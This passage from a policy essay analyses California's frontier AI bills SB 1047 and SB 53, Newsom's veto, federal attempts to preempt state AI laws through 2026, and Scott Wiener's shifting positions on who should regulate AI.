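Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the most persuasive version of this objection in an August 19 letter to the speaker of the State Assembly. They noted that they had fought in Congress to protect California's privacy laws and its special authority over air pollution, but argued that states should defer when the federal interest is substantial. They considered it substantial here because the United States had to protect its lead over China and only the federal government could negotiate international rules. They also doubted that a state law would work,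 because if California restricted the open release of a dangerous model, someone in another state could release it and Californians could download it.

Eshoo had voted against a federal privacy bill for her state's sake, so a general dislike of state power doesn't explain her position. The argument still has weaknesses. A federal law would have the same download problem, because a developer abroad could release a model just as easily. And the two members asked California to defer to "federal legislative efforts", which were proposals that Congress might never pass. They had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which led to NIST's framework for managing AI risks, but companies are free to ignore that framework.

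After the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill*, 2024). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation then asked the members of Congress who had sought the veto to pass the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier AI safety law.

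Wiener's reply that Congress was not acting has therefore held up. It justifies California in protecting its own residents, but it doesn't explain why California's choices should govern everybody else. He came closer to explaining that when he answered Nancy Pelosi's criticism. In a statement quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, he said every large AI lab had already promised to perform the tests the bill required. If so, the main effect of the bill on people in other states would have been to make that promise enforceable. That reduces the burden of letting one state decide, though it gives the other states no say.

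Pelosi's public objection was narrower than Lofgren and Eshoo's, because she opposed this bill without claiming that only Congress could act. She called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as reported in TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as ‘ill-informed’*, but she also said that she wanted California to lead on AI, and pointed to other proposals in its legislature. After the Assembly vote, she said that the state had "the responsibility to do the right thing", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*.

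### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed the bill despite opposition from Washington. The Assembly approved it 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with people who believed that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to rest on empirical evidence and science. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties.

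Newsom rejected the bill's use of cost and computing power to measure danger. He thought a smaller, specialized model might be as dangerous as a large one, and a law covering only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

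The Assembly committee's June analysis partly supports Newsom's complaint about size. Its staff accepted that models below the threshold might cause a critical harm and that those above it might prove harmless. The final bill allowed a state agency to revise the computing threshold but not to remove the $100 million minimum, so the law would not have covered a dangerous new model that cost less. Newsom's complaint about basic functions is less convincing, because the bill addressed what a model could help a terrorist do, which doesn't depend on whether most customers use it for simple tasks like drafting emails.

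He was closer to Lofgren on timing. He mentioned the guidance that the AI Safety Institute was developing and the risk analyses his own agencies were conducting, and wanted legislation informed by such work.

In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener summed up the governor's criticism as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", but welcomed Newsom's agreement that California had a role. He blamed Congress's "continuing paralysis" for leaving AI developers without binding rules, and said California had missed a chance to lead again, as it had on data privacy and net neutrality.

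The comparison is only partly apt, because Governor Brown signed both of those laws, whereas Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The 2018 laws are evidence that a state can act when Congress doesn't, but they don't settle whether SB 1047 was a good way to do it. Wiener later took a practical view of the defeat, telling Route Fifty in February 2026, "We tried one approach, the governor vetoed it," and describing SB 53 as another.

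## SB 53 and the federal attempts to override state AI laws

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academic experts for advice on frontier models, and they published their report in June 2025. In July Wiener added transparency rules to SB 53, his existing bill on whistleblowers and public computing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted at the time that he had left out some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, such as liability for developers. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

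### What SB 53 requires

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as in SB 1047. The law sets no minimum training cost, but it reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company of that size must:

- publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its models from theft, and then follow that framework;
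- summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without human oversight, or a model evading control. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk.

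SB 53 requires no outside audits and gives California no power to stop a release. Each company writes its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that could owe it. Smaller developers don't face this penalty. Route Fifty reported that Wiener rejected the complaint that companies would "grade their own homework", telling a Washington conference in February 2026 that the public and experts would do the grading. They can do that only as far as they can check what a company publishes. The law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk helps, but an auditor would help more. Wiener predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

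SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is about as strict as California's rules, or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal version instead, even if that means reporting only to the federal government, but breaking the federal rule also violates SB 53. Developers don't have this option for the law's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports or whistleblowers. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

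SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco cannot pass a stricter one for the companies based there. Wiener's law therefore restricts local governments in much the way he doesn't want Congress to restrict California. He can answer that SB 53 also set statewide rules, but a supporter of federal preemption could say the same of any federal law that set substantive rules of its own.

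In June 2025, New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred some dangerous releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. Illinois has since passed a related law. These laws are better evidence than the privacy law for Wiener's hope that other states will follow California, although in New York, California's example made the law weaker.

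### From the moratorium to the bills of December 2026

Congress nearly blocked SB 53 before Newsom could sign it. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Senate rules restrict such bills to fiscal matters, so Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband money. A late compromise to shorten it to five years failed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Late that year, Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and failed again.

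President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some of their BEAD money. He also asked the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs. The order named Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example, but an FCC disclosure standard would threaten SB 53 more directly.

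The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026. In March the White House published the legislative framework the order had called for. The White House asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI and to keep states from regulating AI development, while leaving them general powers over matters such as fraud and child protection. It also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. Neither step displaced any state law, including SB 53, which had taken effect on January 1.

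The next attempt to override state AI laws offered much more in exchange. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes three years of preemption for state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, as SB 53 plainly does, along with a voluntary federal testing program and disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI.

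Democrats split over the draft. A few backed it, but the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that it would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum, as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law.

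On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments and avoid a patchwork of state rules. A Senate draft followed in September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

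By December 4 the debate had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator demand limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

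Bullock dates a shift in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. The administration also shifted. A White House group has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report, which is more than SB 53 requires. Still, only the SAFE draft has a Republican backer, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Giving up preemption may have made federal regulation more acceptable to Democrats but harder to pass through a divided government.

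### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption want companies to face one set of obligations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road". He and Trahan also argued in June that a law on such an important technology would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Republicans will support safety rules only in exchange for a uniform national standard, insisting that states stay free to regulate could leave people in most states with no protection. The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 raised the same problem.

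In August 2025 OpenAI proposed a milder solution. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, warned Newsom in a letter that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. He suggested that California treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 adopts a small part of this idea in its option for incident reporting. Adopting all of it would have let a company replace a duty under California law with a voluntary agreement whose requirements California had no say over.

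So far the patchwork of state laws on frontier safety is small. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, California usually within 15 days, and a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. Its lawyers will still have to keep track of two statutes and deal with two sets of officials, and the cost grows with every state that passes its own law. But the objection to differing state laws is about paperwork until two states impose requirements that a developer can't meet at the same time.

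Andreessen Horowitz made a constitutional version of the argument in 2025, proposing that states punish harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave model development to Congress because rules on development impose costs across the country. The Supreme Court upheld California's pork law in 2023, but most of the justices kept the dormant Commerce Clause test that lets courts strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

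SB 53 should do fairly well under that test. According to its legislative findings, the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the added burden is light. The benefit is hard to measure, but a judge can find some value in a disclosure law without being certain that it will prevent a disaster. A state law that halted training runs would be much easier to challenge.

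### Wiener's answer

Wiener gave his fullest reply at the State of the Net conference in Washington on February 9, 2026. He argued that Congress could not decline to act and also forbid the states from acting. He called the preemption proposals "ham-handed" because they were broad enough to block state laws against deepfake pornography, though he doubted that was their aim.

This is a strong objection to the moratorium, which would have removed state rules and put almost nothing in their place. It also applies to much of the March framework. It doesn't apply to the Obernolte-Trahan draft, because under that draft Congress would have acted. Wiener had not seen the draft in February.

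Another of his remarks at the conference could also serve as an objection to the June draft. He said he did not want SB 53 to be the only national standard because AI is not "frozen in amber" and legislators keep learning about it. On this view, even a good federal law should leave states free to go further, since it may soon be out of date. The draft's three-year limit partly meets this objection, but three years is a long time in AI policy. Three years before the draft appeared, Wiener had not yet published even an outline of SB 1047.

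### Would the net neutrality ruling protect AI laws?

The Ninth Circuit let SB 822 stand because an agency without authority over broadband could not preempt California's rules. How much that ruling helps SB 53 depends on which power the federal government uses to try to override the law.

The logic of the Ninth Circuit's ruling on SB 822 protects state AI laws from an executive order, since a president needs authority from Congress to displace state law, just as an agency does. The order can still send Justice Department lawyers to court with other arguments. Besides the Commerce Clause, they could use the First Amendment, which played no part in the SB 822 ruling. In 2024 the same court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handle hate speech and other contentious content. SB 53 also compels companies to publish information, though reports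 on a product's safety are closer to the factual disclosures that courts usually allow.

**An agency rule** is the closest parallel to the dispute over SB 822. No statute clearly gives the FCC power over AI models. If it classified them as information services, it would have little authority to regulate them and so little authority to preempt state laws, as it did with broadband. The FTC is in a stronger position because it polices deception in most industries. But an FTC policy statement is not a binding rule, and a state law against false safety claims hardly conflicts with a federal ban on deception.

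That protection would shrink if Wiener got the federal regulator he wants. An agency that could set safety standards for frontier models might also be able to decide that none are needed, and under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning that decision could override state law. A future president could appoint a regulator who would decide this, much as the FCC's new majority repealed net neutrality in 2017. To prevent this, Congress would have to say in the statute that states may adopt stricter rules.

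The ruling gives no protection against a funding condition, because a state that takes the money accepts the terms. California's dispute over its BEAD grant shows how hard it is for a state to refuse. Still, a condition against AI laws would be harder to defend than the one against net neutrality. The Supreme Court expects conditions to relate to the purpose of the grant, and the Commerce Department could at least argue that net neutrality rules raise costs for the companies building the networks. A safety law for frontier models has very little effect on the cost of laying fiber. If Congress wrote the condition, as Senate Republicans tried to do in 2025, California could no longer argue that the department had exceeded its powers, but it could still argue that the condition was coercive or unrelated to the grant's purpose.

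If Congress passed a statute that clearly preempted SB 53, nothing in the SB 822 litigation would save it, and by its own terms SB 53 would give way. Only a bare moratorium, with no federal duties of its own, might be vulnerable, because Congress may not simply order states out of a field. Wiener's complaint about doing nothing while forbidding others to act therefore has a weak legal parallel. The moratorium's defenders would reply that it gives developers a federal right to operate free of state rules, which is how the Supreme Court has described the law that deregulated the airlines. The objection would not apply to a statute like the June draft, which includes federal duties alongside its preemption clause.

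SB 822 is thus a good precedent for defending state AI laws against federal officials who act without Congress. But the most important threat to those laws is a federal statute overriding them, which SB 822 has never faced.

### Wiener's position as he moves to Congress

In January 2025, just after Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, Wiener said that protecting the public would "have to happen at the state level", as quoted in Playbook's *A State's Issue*. As a candidate for Congress, he instead wanted to begin by making California's net neutrality and AI safety rules national, Mission Local (2026) reported in May.

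Scott Wiener's campaign platform, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, goes well beyond SB 53. Wiener proposed a civilian federal regulator, minimum safety standards verified by independent third parties, and steep fines. If a lab repeatedly and willfully broke the standards, courts could halt its development work until it complied. He also wanted developers to publish their complete model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave. On preemption, he promised to defend the states' right to govern "when Washington won't".

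That condition left open what he would say if Washington did regulate AI. He addressed this after the election in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America summarized. He backed a strong federal regulator, pointing to legislation from Representative Ro Khanna, and called for audits, testing and a kill switch, much of which he had tried to require in SB 1047. He still opposed broad preemption, now arguing that states serve as laboratories. Unlike his complaint about federal inaction, that argument would apply even if Congress passed a good law.

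SB 53 is a fair example of a state acting as a policy laboratory, since New York moved toward it and Wiener's federal platform builds on it. But the comparison is weaker for rules on training, because they would affect other states whether or not those states copied them, unlike the usual state experiment.

His proposals have also moved toward measures that a single state could hardly impose. At the Axios event on December 3, where he called for a cap on computing power and a block on self-improving AI, he said the remaining computing power should go toward consumer products and safety research, according to Lotz. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Khanna planned a similar ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. A developer could avoid a state cap by training elsewhere, and a state that tried to apply its cap to training outside its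 borders would face a serious Commerce Clause challenge. Wiener's position on such limits is now close to what Lofgren and Eshoo told him in 2024, that some AI risks need a national law.

Public First Action, a group that favors AI regulation and receives substantial funding from Anthropic, also spent more than $3 million supporting his campaign. Opponents criticized the support, and Wiener replied that the group backed him because he was the first lawmaker to introduce and pass AI regulation. That is believable, since he was writing such bills well before he ran for Congress.

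Wiener's view of who should regulate AI has changed less than his view of what regulation should contain. He still objects to broad preemption, even as he moves to Congress, which would gain power from it. Because his objection is to "broad" preemption, he could accept a narrower kind, perhaps a single federal rule on computing power with states free to regulate the rest. He would not have to decide whether to accept narrower preemption under any of the three bills pending in December, because all of them leave stronger state laws in place.
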